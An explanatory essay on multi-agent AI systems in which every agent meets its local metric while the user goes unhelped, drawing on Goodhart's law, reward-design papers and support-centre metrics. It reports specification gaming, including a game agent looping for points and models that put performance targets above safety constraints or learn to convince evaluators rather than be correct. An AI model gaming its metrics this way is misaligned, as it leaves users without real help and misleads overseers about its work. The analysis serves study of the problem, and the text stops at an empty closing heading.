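# When every AI agent meets its own target and the system still fails its user

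## What does it mean for every agent to succeed while the system fails?

An AI agent is a language model or other program that has a role and a set of tools and works towards a task in several steps. A program that looks up a customer's account and uses the result to decide what to look up next is an agent, but one that returns a single answer to a single question is not. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers agents that delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Several agents that divide a task and pass work to one another form a multi-agent system. Every agent in such a system can do well by the measure its designers chose for it while the system as a whole fails, leaving the person it is meant to serve no better off.

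Companies build these systems because dividing the work often improves the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. This lead agent is an orchestrator, the agent or program that splits the task and assigns the parts. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2%. Early versions, however, divided the work poorly. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each subagent had researched the shortage as instructed, but together they left parts of it uncovered.

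A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building software, a sorting agent transfers a customer to a refund agent with a short note saying that the reason is a duplicate charge and the priority is high. The refund agent also sees the whole conversation so far, unless the programmer filters it. A companion guide, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, recommends that designers first decide which agent owns the final answer, and that they give each specialist "a narrow job". This is sensible because a narrow job is easier to describe and test. It also makes it natural to measure each agent separately. A local metric is a measure of one agent's own work, taken at or before its handoff. The overall outcome is what the whole system achieves for the people it is meant to serve.

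### A customer charged twice

Suppose a subscription company charges a customer's $40 monthly payment twice on the same day, and the customer writes to its support system to ask for the second $40 back. Three agents handle the message in turn. The first replies to the customer and sorts the request, and its local metric is reply time. The second gathers information from the customer's account, and its metric is the number of fields it extracts. The third writes the full answer, and its metric is the factual accuracy of the text.

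The first agent replies in four seconds, thanks the customer and passes the message on as a "billing question". The second extracts thirty-one fields, including the postal address, both payments and the date of the last password change. The third writes three correct paragraphs explaining that the plan costs $40 a month, payment is due on the third, and approved refunds reach a card within ten working days. The company's dashboard shows that all three agents met their targets, but nobody has approved a refund, so the customer is still $40 short.

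The case is fictional and a little unfair, since many real systems would include a refund agent, as OpenAI's example does. But support managers used all three measures, or similar ones, long before language models, and for obvious reasons. Customers dislike waiting, an agent with too little information guesses, and false statements do harm.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A company measures reply time because it cannot easily measure whether the customer's problem went away, which may become clear only days later, on a bank statement the company never sees. Reply time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Misspecification is a gap between the goal that somebody wrote down or measured and the goal they meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines goal misspecification as the case where the goal a model receives is an imperfect proxy for the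 intended one and unintended behaviour follows. It gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* credits the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It argues that this version cannot be right as it stands, because Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. On this reading, Goodhart's law is a warning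 about what pressure does to a measure and does not rule out targets. For example, a support desk would not serve anyone better just because it stopped measuring reply time.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal. The simplest, regressional, needs only noise. If the proxy is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal, selecting cases with a high M selects for both high G and lucky noise, so G tends to be lower than M suggests. For example, if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, a case that scores 4 on the proxy will on average score 2 on the goal. In the extremal version, pressure pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Quick replies may go with good service when "quick" means an hour rather than a day,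 but have little to do with it when "quick" means four seconds. In the causal version, somebody acts on the proxy directly, for example by adding an automatic thank-you message that cuts reply time and changes nothing else. Only the adversarial version requires an agent with different goals, as in the possibly legendary story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

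The charge can stand even if none of the three support agents is adversarial. This matters because it is unclear in what sense a language-model agent pursues its metric at all. In classical reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which shapes every update. According to *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026), language-model agents have no equivalent of that explicit reward. This claim is too broad, since developers do train some agents on task scores, but it fits many systems that companies assemble from ready-made models. In those systems, the metric can still affect behavior if it is written into the agent's instructions ("reply within ten seconds"), or if designers try several versions of an agent and keep whichever scores best. Such selection is enough to produce the regressional and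 extremal effects, even if the agent doesn't know the metric exists.

### From one agent to several

The standard example of misspecification involves a single agent. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

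Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They class the points in the boat-racing game as a shaping reward, which designers add for steps on the way to the goal because the agent reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from it. A local metric in a multi-agent system similarly rewards a step. Language models show the same problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models put performance indicators ahead of ethical, legal or safety constraints, sometimes while recognising the violation.

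Still, the boat's failure was easy to diagnose. There was only one score, it was plainly a bad measure, and anyone watching the screen could see the boat going in circles. Dividing the work among agents changes this in two ways.

A metric can be reasonable for the role it measures and still harm the next agent's work. An extraction agent that returns thirty-one fields has been thorough, but the writing agent then has to find two identical payments among addresses and dates. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a common case involving a verifier, an agent that checks another agent's work before the system accepts it. Searching agents deliver an answer that already meets the user's need, but the verifier rejects it and then rejects the revision too, until a run that had succeeded may end in failure. Shen and colleagues attribute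 this to the verifier giving too much weight to its own aim of admitting only answers beyond doubt. Strictness is desirable in a verifier, and a test of the verifier alone might well reward it, particularly if the test counted the bad answers it caught but not the good answers it refused.

The other change is that an important goal can belong to no role. In the double-charge case, none of the three job descriptions includes the refund, so no local metric is wrong, but the set of metrics is incomplete. Nobody can discover this by inspecting the metrics one at a time.

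Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*. They write that aligning every agent separately is not enough, because measures of individual agents miss cases where each part is at its best but the whole is not. Their position paper relies on a review of other work, including a finding that adding more capable agents can make a group perform worse. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence that teams behave differently from their members, reporting the contrast in its title for teams that pursue a business goal.

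### Neighbouring failures

A group of agents can also produce disappointing results in other ways, and what a designer should do depends on the kind of failure.

Had the third support agent mistakenly promised refunds within two days instead of ten, its accuracy score would have dropped, and a more capable model would have been a natural remedy. In the double charge case, no score drops. More capable agents under the same metrics might reply in two seconds, extract forty fields and write even more accurate paragraphs while still failing the user. Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification can matter more as agents improve, because a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would have missed.

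An agent may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it earned reward by following another agent, an expert that always visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order. The trained agent followed it anyway and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Because the reward was correct, the failure appeared in the score as soon as conditions changed. When the reward is misspecified, the score stays high despite the failure because the error is in the score itself.

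Some agents have rival owners. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are set to seek different prices, and a poor result for one may be what the other's owner hoped for. Both sides can also lose. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* describes pairs of language-model agents with opposed objectives that drift into an agreement satisfying neither, and attributes this to the lack of a shared goal. But better metrics would not remove the conflict between the owners. The three support agents, by contrast, have one owner, who presumably wants the customer to get the money back. If the company would secretly rather keep the $40, the system is not misspecified, because it does what its owner intended. The conflict is then between the company and the customer.

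### Older work on organisations

People who study human organisations encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts who advised governments and firms tended to adopt the first plausible criterion they thought of. Hitch argued that an exact calculation with the wrong criterion answers the wrong question. Hitch also thought that economic theory was the only discipline to have explored how lower-level and higher-level choices relate. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up in the same journal, starts from that remark.

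McKean, Hitch's colleague at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, elaborated the idea in a talk that April. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), he defined sub-optimisation as the choice among a fairly narrow list of options by any administrative level below the top. The word did not yet mean a failure. No head office can weigh every option at once, so it has to delegate, and the danger is that a department may judge its options by the wrong test. The firm as a whole may lose profit when a sales department maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, or when a foreman minimises rejected parts. Government offices, which have no profits to check against, might count letters written per typist. McKean also noted that a delivery department looking for the cheapest way to reach every customer within 48 hours feels its own costs directly but may easily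 ignore those it creates for other departments, much as a factory ignores the laundry bills its smoke causes in the town.

Two decades later, the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its most quoted title, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). His examples came from politics, medicine, business and universities, which hope for good teaching but reward professors mostly for research and publication. One cause Kerr identified was a fascination with objective criteria, which leads managers to reward whatever they can count, and a count of account fields is a criterion of this kind.

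McKean proposed that each department use the test that top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves. Simpler arrangements would work in some cases but not others. McKean observed that soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department would wish, but if they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might suit the department poorly. The alignment condition is an exact version of McKean's demand. It requires that any change that raises an agent's local score, with the other agents held fixed, must not lower the overall outcome.

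## Why can every local score rise while the overall result falls?

In symbols, the alignment condition becomes something a designer can test. Let aᵢ stand for agent i's way of working, meaning its model, instructions and settings. The overall outcome G and agent i's local score gᵢ both depend on what all the agents do. The alignment condition holds if, for every agent i and any two ways of working aᵢ and aᵢ′:

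if gᵢ(aᵢ′, others) > gᵢ(aᵢ, others), then G(aᵢ′, others) ≥ G(aᵢ, others)

Holding the other agents fixed means keeping their models and instructions the same throughout, but their outputs can still change. When the extraction agent passes on different data, the writing agent writes something different, so a change in extraction reaches the customer.

### Two published versions

The mathematics goes back to David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer start from a "world utility" that rates the behaviour of a whole system. They ask how to turn it into a private score for each agent, so that agents pursuing their own scores do not work against each other. They point out that most sciences study the reverse question of what overall behaviour follows from given local rules.

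Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system *factored* if every agent's score ranks its own options exactly as G does. This means that for any two situations that differ only in what one agent does at the start, that agent's score is at least as high in the first as in the second if and only if G is. This is stricter than the alignment condition. A system that gives every agent a constant score of 1 satisfies the alignment condition, because the score never rises, but it isn't factored, because an agent could raise G without changing its score. In a factored system, an agent's score rises whenever its choice raises G and never rises when its choice lowers G. Reply time fails both requirements if the sorting agent gains by dropping a useful question and gets nothing for noticing that a charge appears twice.

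The simplest way to make a system factored is to use a shared reward, where every agent's score is G itself. A difference reward, which is G minus what G would have been without the agent, can also make the system factored.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give a version for pipelines, in which each component passes its output to the next. Suppose component k receives the input xₖ and could return either of two outputs, y⁺ or y⁻. Its local reward rₖ is aligned with the global reward R if, for every input and every such pair:

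if rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(xₖ, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

E is an average over what the downstream components might do with the output. Wu and colleagues estimate it by running those components several times from each candidate.

The average matters because a language model may respond differently to the same input. For example, the writing agent might spot the duplicate payment nine times in ten when the extract is short, but only seven times in ten when it is long. If each length were tried once, the long extract would do better 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), and the two would tie 66% of the time. Somebody who ran only that test could easily conclude that length made no difference.

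A local reward can stop being aligned, or become aligned, when another part of the system changes. If the company replaces the writing agent with a model that handles long extracts well, the field count may become harmless even though the extraction agent and its metric are the same as before. Wu and colleagues' method therefore updates the local rewards as the system changes.

The same study also tested whether a plausible local judgement agrees with the final result. GPT-4o was given twenty examples and asked to score pairs of outputs from the same component. Across five systems, it gave the higher score to the output with the better expected final result 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Local rewards trained on final results did so 78% of the time. Because both outputs came from the same component, many of the differences may have been slight, and a judge might do better when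 the errors are large. Still, the result suggests that an output which looks better on its own won't necessarily serve the next agent better.

Exact alignment is a strict requirement, and *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) uses an approximate form for teams of language-model workers. When one worker alone changes its output, the change in its own payoff must be within a fixed margin of the change in a single team-wide function. A worker that raises its payoff by more than the margin therefore cannot lower the team function, but one that raises it by less might.

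### The double charge in numbers

The support case shows how badly things can go when the condition fails. Suppose the writing agent can now approve refunds, so that the system has a chance of success. Let G be the chance that a customer's case is resolved. This requires that the sorting agent understands the problem, the needed fact reaches the writing agent, and the reply resolves the case. The numbers below are invented.

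| Agent | Change | Local score | Chance that its stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Drops a clarifying question | Reply time falls from 10 seconds to 4 | 0.9 to 0.6 |
| Extraction | Returns four times as many fields and buries the needed one | Field count rises from 8 to 32 | 0.9 to 0.7 |
| Writing | Restates policy instead of dealing with the charge | True sentences rise from 95% to 99% | 0.9 to 0.7 |

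At first G is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. After the changes it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29. The share of customers with a resolved case falls from about 73% to 29%, even though all three local scores improve.

The writing agent can become more accurate by avoiding the statements that the customer needs. It is almost certain to be right when it states the price of the plan, but it could be wrong if it says which of two payments was a mistake.

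Each of the three changes breaks the alignment condition and would lower G by itself, the sorting agent's to 0.49 and either of the others to 0.57. The fall therefore doesn't depend on an unusual interaction between them. Undoing just one change helps less than a manager might hope. If the company brings back the clarifying question but leaves the other two changes in place, G recovers only to 0.44.

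Multiplying the chances assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently, which is probably not quite true, because a confusing message may cause trouble at every stage. The assumption affects how far G falls, but G falls either way. Before the changes, each of the three stages has a 0.9 chance of success, so at most 30% of cases can fail somewhere, and G is at least 0.7 however the failures overlap. After the changes, the sorting agent understands only 60% of cases, so G cannot exceed 0.6.

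The example assumes that no stage can correct a mistake made at an earlier one. If the writing agent could ask the customer what was wrong, dropping the question at the start would do less damage.

### Scores that add up to the outcome

One possible remedy is to choose local scores that add up to G. If G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃, G cannot fall when all three scores rise. So if every score improves and the outcome still worsens, some loss must be missing from all the scores, like the customer's $40 in the double-charge case.

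Agents' scores can add up to the overall score, G, and still be misaligned with it, because an agent can raise its own score while lowering the others' combined score by more. Wolpert and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) in total, which is highest when six people come. The visitors divide that value equally, so the individual shares add up exactly to G.

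The best arrangement found puts six agents on each of six nights and crowds the other 132 into the remaining night, which is then worth almost nothing. An agent in the crowd can raise its own share from roughly zero to 0.31 by moving to a night with six agents, but those six then lose 0.34 between them, so G falls slightly. When every agent learns from its own share, the agents spread out evenly, at about 24 a night, and every night is overcrowded. In a typical run, G averaged 3.25, compared with 13.05 for the best arrangement.

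Road traffic is another example. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses it to explain problems in data networks. Six travellers go from one town to another by two routes. Each route has two stretches. The delay on one is 10 times the number of travellers on it, and the delay on the other is 50 plus that number. With three travellers on each route, everyone has a total delay of 30 + 53 = 83.

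A new link now joins the two routes. It costs 10 plus the number of travellers using it, and lets travellers combine the two stretches that cost little when few people use them. The first traveller to take the link pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, saving 2. But the three travellers on the other route now pay 93 instead of 83, and the total cost rises from 498 to 524. One of those three can then save 1 by also taking the link. After that switch, all six travellers pay 92, and none can lower their own cost by being the only one to change route. The new road has made everyone worse off, an effect known as Braess' paradox.

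The same thing can happen in data networks. In simulations by Wolpert and Tumer, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher when routers sent each packet along its own lowest-cost path than when they used scores designed to be close to factored.

These failures are easier to notice than the double charge because they show up in the participants' own scores. The bar's visitors end up with small shares and the travellers with higher costs.

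### Changes that help alone but hurt together

Even a system that meets the alignment condition perfectly can go wrong, because the condition only compares situations in which one agent changes. Wolpert and colleagues state that their definition does not cover changes to several agents at once.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents check the same piece of work before it goes out. G is 10 when both check. The work of each check subtracts 1 from G, so G rises to 11 if one agent drops its check. If both drop their checks, mistakes go out unnoticed and G is 0. Let each agent's score be G, which makes the system factored. Each agent can then raise its score from 10 to 11 by dropping its check, provided the other keeps checking. If both drop their checks at the same time, each expecting the other to keep checking, G falls to 0.

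If the agents had taken turns, the second one would have seen G fall from 11 to 0 and kept its check. The danger comes from making both changes at once. A company could make the same mistake even if neither agent decides anything. Two engineering teams might each test a cheaper version of their own agent with last month's version of the other, find an improvement, and release it on the same day.

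Wolpert and Tumer give a similar case from data routing. Two routers can each send a packet by a private link at a cost of 2, or by a shared link whose total cost is the cube of the number of packets on it. If both use their private links, the total cost is 4. The total falls to 3 if one moves to the shared link, but rises to 8 if both do.

The obvious protection is to test the combined changes before accepting them. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) builds this into a method for teams of language-model agents. Each agent proposes changes to its own part of a shared solution while the rest stays fixed. A verifier scores the whole solution with each proposal included. A coordinator then either accepts only proposals that cannot affect one another or has the verifier test combinations.

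The paper's main experiment used agents based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to plan routes for nine robots on a grid. Three agents controlled three robots each. The overall loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times plus 100 for each collision, but an agent's local objective counted only its own robots and the collisions among them. In a small example from the paper, robots A and B each arrive after two steps if both set off at once, but they collide and the loss is 104. If B waits for one step, they avoid the collision and the loss is only 5. If different agents control A and B, the local objective for B's agent counts the delay but not the collision, so the agent scores better by not waiting.

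With only these local objectives, the team rarely found a plan without collisions. Ilin and Richtárik then added a correction that gave each agent information about collisions the verifier had already found with other agents' robots, and the team found a collision-free plan in every run. Because the agents and the task stayed the same, the comparison is unusually direct evidence that the gap between local and overall scores caused the failure.

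The experiment also gives some idea of how much parallel changes interfere. On average, the sum of the proposals' separate gains was about 1.2 times the combined gain from the best tested combination. A ratio of 1 would mean that the accepted changes captured the full sum, while 3 was the worst case the theory allowed for this team. Interference was therefore fairly mild, at least for agents that already knew about many of the likely collisions.

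### Stuck at a poor joint choice

Taking turns avoids the trouble with the two checks but can cause another problem. Suppose two agents exchange files, and both use method A, which gives G = 5. If both used method B, G would be 8. If they used different methods, neither could read the other's files, and G would be 0. Suppose again that each agent's score is G itself. An agent that switches to B alone lowers its score from 5 to 0, so both stay with A indefinitely and never reach G = 8, even though their scores are aligned with the overall result.

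Wolpert and Tumer explain in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that the Nash equilibria of a factored system, where no agent can improve its own score by changing alone, are local maxima of G. A local maximum may be well below the best possible result. The convergence proof by Wu and colleagues has the same limit. Under its assumptions, their method reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, but this is not necessarily the best configuration of the whole system.

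Ilin and Richtárik call this a single-block trap. In their example, two software modules share an interface that can change only if someone edits both at once. Testing combinations doesn't help, because neither agent can find an improvement alone, so each returns its current work and the coordinator has nothing new to combine. Someone with authority over both agents, such as the orchestrator, would have to propose the joint change.

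It is hard to say how common such traps are. Ilin and Richtárik's convergence proof assumes they don't occur. It requires that the best improvements each agent could make alone add up to at least some fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the optimum. In the recorded robot runs, the fraction never fell below 0.43. They could check this because the best possible plan was known, which is partly why they chose robots over software. Nobody knows what the best version of a large program would be.

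Exact alignment is also not always the best target. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert and Lawson (2001) simulated systems of 50 learning agents and found that some less aligned scores consistently beat exactly aligned ones. The less aligned scores gave each agent a clearer signal of the effects of its own actions. An agent may learn little from a perfectly aligned score when that score also depends on 49 other agents.

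### Social pathologies

*Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) argues that people who build multi-agent systems usually assume that better performance by one or more agents will improve the system if the other agents' performance stays the same. The paper calls this the "local improvement assumption" and defines a social pathology as a pattern of interaction in which it fails. It distinguishes four kinds of social pathology.

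The best-known case is the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse something they share. In the paper's example, ten agents use a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work, exactly the 8 that each agent needs. When an eleventh agent joins, switching uses 22 units, so the newcomer gains but the total useful work falls to 78. Taken literally, the local improvement assumption does not cover this case, because the other ten agents' performance drops. The alignment condition does, because it holds the other agents' actions fixed, not their performance.

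In lock-in, agents gain by conforming to one another, so the group may settle on an inferior standard or lose the diversity it needs to cope with sudden change. The agents stuck with method A are a simple case. In blocking, an agent occupies a role that another could fill better. In cycling, each agent's adjustment gives another agent a reason to adjust, as in an arms race, and the group spends its effort without making progress. Unlike the other two, cycling can't be detected from a single comparison between two situations.

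Jensen and Lesser argue by example and report no experiments, but *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some evidence that language-model agents fall into the first of these patterns. Agents requested shares of a limited resource over several rounds, and the system cut what they received when demand was excessive. They got a report on allocations and cuts after every round, yet they kept asking for too much. The system was more efficient when instructions put its rules ahead of the quality of each agent's own task, or merged the two goals, than when they put task quality first, but cuts were still necessary in both cases. Telling agents about the overall result, or even telling them to care about it, only partly made up for the lack of aligned incentives.

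A designer could guarantee the local improvement assumption by making the agents fully independent. But as Jensen and Lesser note, this would also remove the beneficial interactions that are the reason for having several agents. For example, when one agent posts its findings where the others can read them, its local work helps them all.

### When several agents bend one another's proxies

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. Manheim then asked what changes when several agents pursue proxies at once. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* describes five types of failure.

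Accidental steering happens when one agent changes the system in a way another did not anticipate, causing the other's proxy to fail. Suppose the field count is a decent guide to the quality of an extract as long as requests are specific. If the sorting agent starts passing on vague requests, the extraction agent collects a bit of everything, and a high count no longer indicates much about quality. According to the post, steering is a particular worry when agents have closely related goals, even aligned ones.

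Coordination failure happens when agents with compatible goals clash. For example, two research agents working for the same employer might use up a shared search allowance by repeating each other's queries.

The remaining types involve an opponent and a victim. In adversarial misalignment, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's understanding, as when a chess program picks the openings its rival plays worst. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds the victim false or selected evidence, such as fake reviews. In goal co-option, the opponent alters the victim's goal or uses a quirk in it to make the victim serve the opponent.

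Accidental steering and coordination failure can occur among agents with the same aim, while adversarial misalignment, spoofing and co-option need agents whose aims differ. The three support agents have one owner and are not in conflict, so the first two are the more plausible explanations of their failure. The distinction is not strict, because local metrics can give agents on the same team different aims. If a company scores a searching agent on accepted answers and a verifier on rejected ones, each raises its score by lowering the other's, although both work for the same user.

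The list's categories are informal, and according to the post they may be incomplete or overlap. Most of the post's examples come from human affairs. The list adds to the alignment condition an explanation of how a reasonable metric can become unreliable even when the agent it measures doesn't change.

When agents have differing aims, their own scores also tend to show it. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies a simplified mathematical model in which two agents take turns revising a shared estimate, each moving it towards its own fixed target. The estimate generally settles between the two targets, so neither agent reaches its own. If both pull equally hard in every direction, it settles halfway. Each agent's score would show the shortfall, whereas the support agents meet all their targets.

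### What gets lost when a goal is divided

Jensen and Lesser start from agents that already have local scores. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) starts earlier, when a designer splits the intended global specification, F*, into local specifications, F₁ to Fₙ, for the system's parts. The paper calls it emergence when the agents together satisfy F₁ to Fₙ but the system violates F*. The designer approximates twice, first by splitting F* and then by training or programming agents that meet their local specifications only most of the time. Better training can reduce the error from the second approximation but not from the first.

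They illustrate this with gridworlds, simple simulations in which agents move from square to square. Each agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The global goal is to collect all the targets in as few steps as possible. They developed each agent's behaviour separately and then ran two agents together, much as a factory might combine machines from different suppliers.

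In one grid, two agents had to collect five coins. Both headed for the same coin, the nearer agent got there first, and the other then followed it from coin to coin without collecting any. Collecting all five took 20 steps. When the researchers adjusted the costs, or let the learning agent take the other's position into account, the agents divided the coins between them. The chasing appeared in 15 of 20 random arrangements, and the adjustments saved at least four steps on average.

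In the other grid, the agents had to swap rooms through a single door. Each took its shortest path, and they reached the door at the same moment, so neither could pass. The run ended after 30 steps without either agent reaching its target.

These failures are partly a result of the setup, because the researchers developed agents that ignored each other and placed them where their paths would clash. But language-model agents may face a similar situation when designers test each one alone. Either agent would have earned full marks on an empty grid, and only a joint run could reveal the deadlock. For the learning agents, the researchers resolved the deadlock by giving one of them an extra target away from the door. This added two steps to its path, and both agents then reached their targets in 13 steps on average. On an empty grid, the same detour would have lowered the agent's score by two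 points.

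## How does rewarding speed produce answers that do not help?

A support agent's speed is usually measured from when a customer's message arrives to when the agent replies or closes the conversation. If the reply doesn't help, the customer may write again, wait for a transfer or give up, but all of that happens after the measurement ends. The agent's score therefore includes the time it spends getting an answer right, but not the trouble a wrong answer causes the customer.

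Suppose a customer who has both a subscription and a parcel on its way writes "please cancel it". The agent can ask which one the customer means, or guess. Let q be the chance that the guess is wrong, c the minutes a question takes, and d the minutes the customer loses to a wrong guess. Asking saves time on average whenever q × d is greater than c. If a question takes one minute and a wrong guess loses the customer twenty, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. But the agent's speed score counts only c, so guessing scores better even when the guess is wrong half the time.

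The agent can save more time by interpreting an ambiguous request in whichever way is easiest to answer. A request to cancel, for example, might mean ending a subscription, which may need only a standard paragraph, or stopping a parcel, which means contacting the courier. The agent can also send a link to a help page and close the case. It need not intend any of this, because keeping the fastest of several versions of an agent favours those that ask fewer questions and check less.

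### When customers come back, and when they don't

Repeat contacts can take more time than hurrying saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful agent spends 6 minutes on each contact and resolves 80% of them, while a hurried agent spends 4 minutes and resolves 50%. If each contact takes t minutes and has the same chance p of resolving the case, and every unresolved customer comes back, a case needs 1/p contacts on average and t/p minutes of work. The careful agent needs 1.25 contacts and 7.5 minutes per case, and the hurried agent needs 2 contacts and 8 minutes. The hurried agent spends a third less time on each contact but more time on each case. It also looks more productive, because each repeat contact adds to its count of contacts handled.

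If only half of the unresolved customers come back each time, the careful agent eventually resolves 89% of cases and spends 6.7 minutes per customer, while the hurried agent resolves 67% and spends 5.3 minutes. The hurried agent's average is now lower, even with every repeat contact counted, because a third of its customers leave without help.

### What the usual measures leave out

Support managers commonly use four measures, and an agent can do well on any of them without solving the customer's problem.

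| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First response time | Time from the customer's message to the first reply | Whether the reply contains any help |
| Average handling time | Time spent on each contact until it ends | Later contacts about the same problem |
| Containment rate | Share of contacts that never reach a human | Whether those customers got help or gave up |
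| Resolution rate | Share of contacts that the operator classes as solved | Failures that the operator's definition does not recognise |

Telephone services also report an average speed of answer, the average time callers wait for somebody to pick up. The Social Security Administration (SSA), the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found the published figures accurate under that definition. The average for June 2025 was 13.3 minutes, but Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callers who stayed on the line that month waited an average of 64.5 minutes. Both figures can be right if roughly four in five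 callers took a callback.

The average also omits about 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 that ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback, never received one or found all the lines busy. Even so, SSA OIG found that the agency served 68 million callers that year, 65% more than the year before, and that waits had shortened.

Automation accounts for much of the increase, so it matters whether it helps callers. It handled almost 2.9 million SSA calls a month in 2025, up from about 300,000. In a post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but the survey excluded callers who dealt only with the automated system. SSA (2026) nevertheless describes 90% of calls as "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". A callback only starts a conversation, and a caller who leaves an automated menu may have found an answer or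 lost patience.

Taxpayer surveys about voicebots at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, give some idea of how large that difference can be. The IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises the findings of Erin Collins, who heads the IRS office that represents taxpayers. The IRS sent about 35 million calls to voicebots in 2025. Only about half of the taxpayers surveyed found the bot for tracking refunds helpful, and 40% said the same of the bot for amended returns. A containment rate would count every caller who stayed with the bot as a success.

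A support agent's resolution rate depends on how its operator counts customers who stop replying. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, distinguishes two kinds of resolution in its guide *Autonomous Resolution*. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is solved, while a "soft" one requires only that the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom uses the looser test for billing, according to a company reply quoted in bosbeest's forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. It bills a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, so a customer who goes silent counts as resolved.

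In the invented example, the hurried agent fails in half of its contacts, and half of those customers come back. If everyone else is silent, and the company counts silence as a resolution but deducts reopened cases, the agent's resolution rate is 75%, although it solves only 50% of contacts. If no disappointed customer came back, the rate would be 100%. The user who began *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) says that Intercom does deduct a resolution when the customer reopens the same conversation, but was asking about customers who telephone or send an email instead.

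### Evidence from support centres

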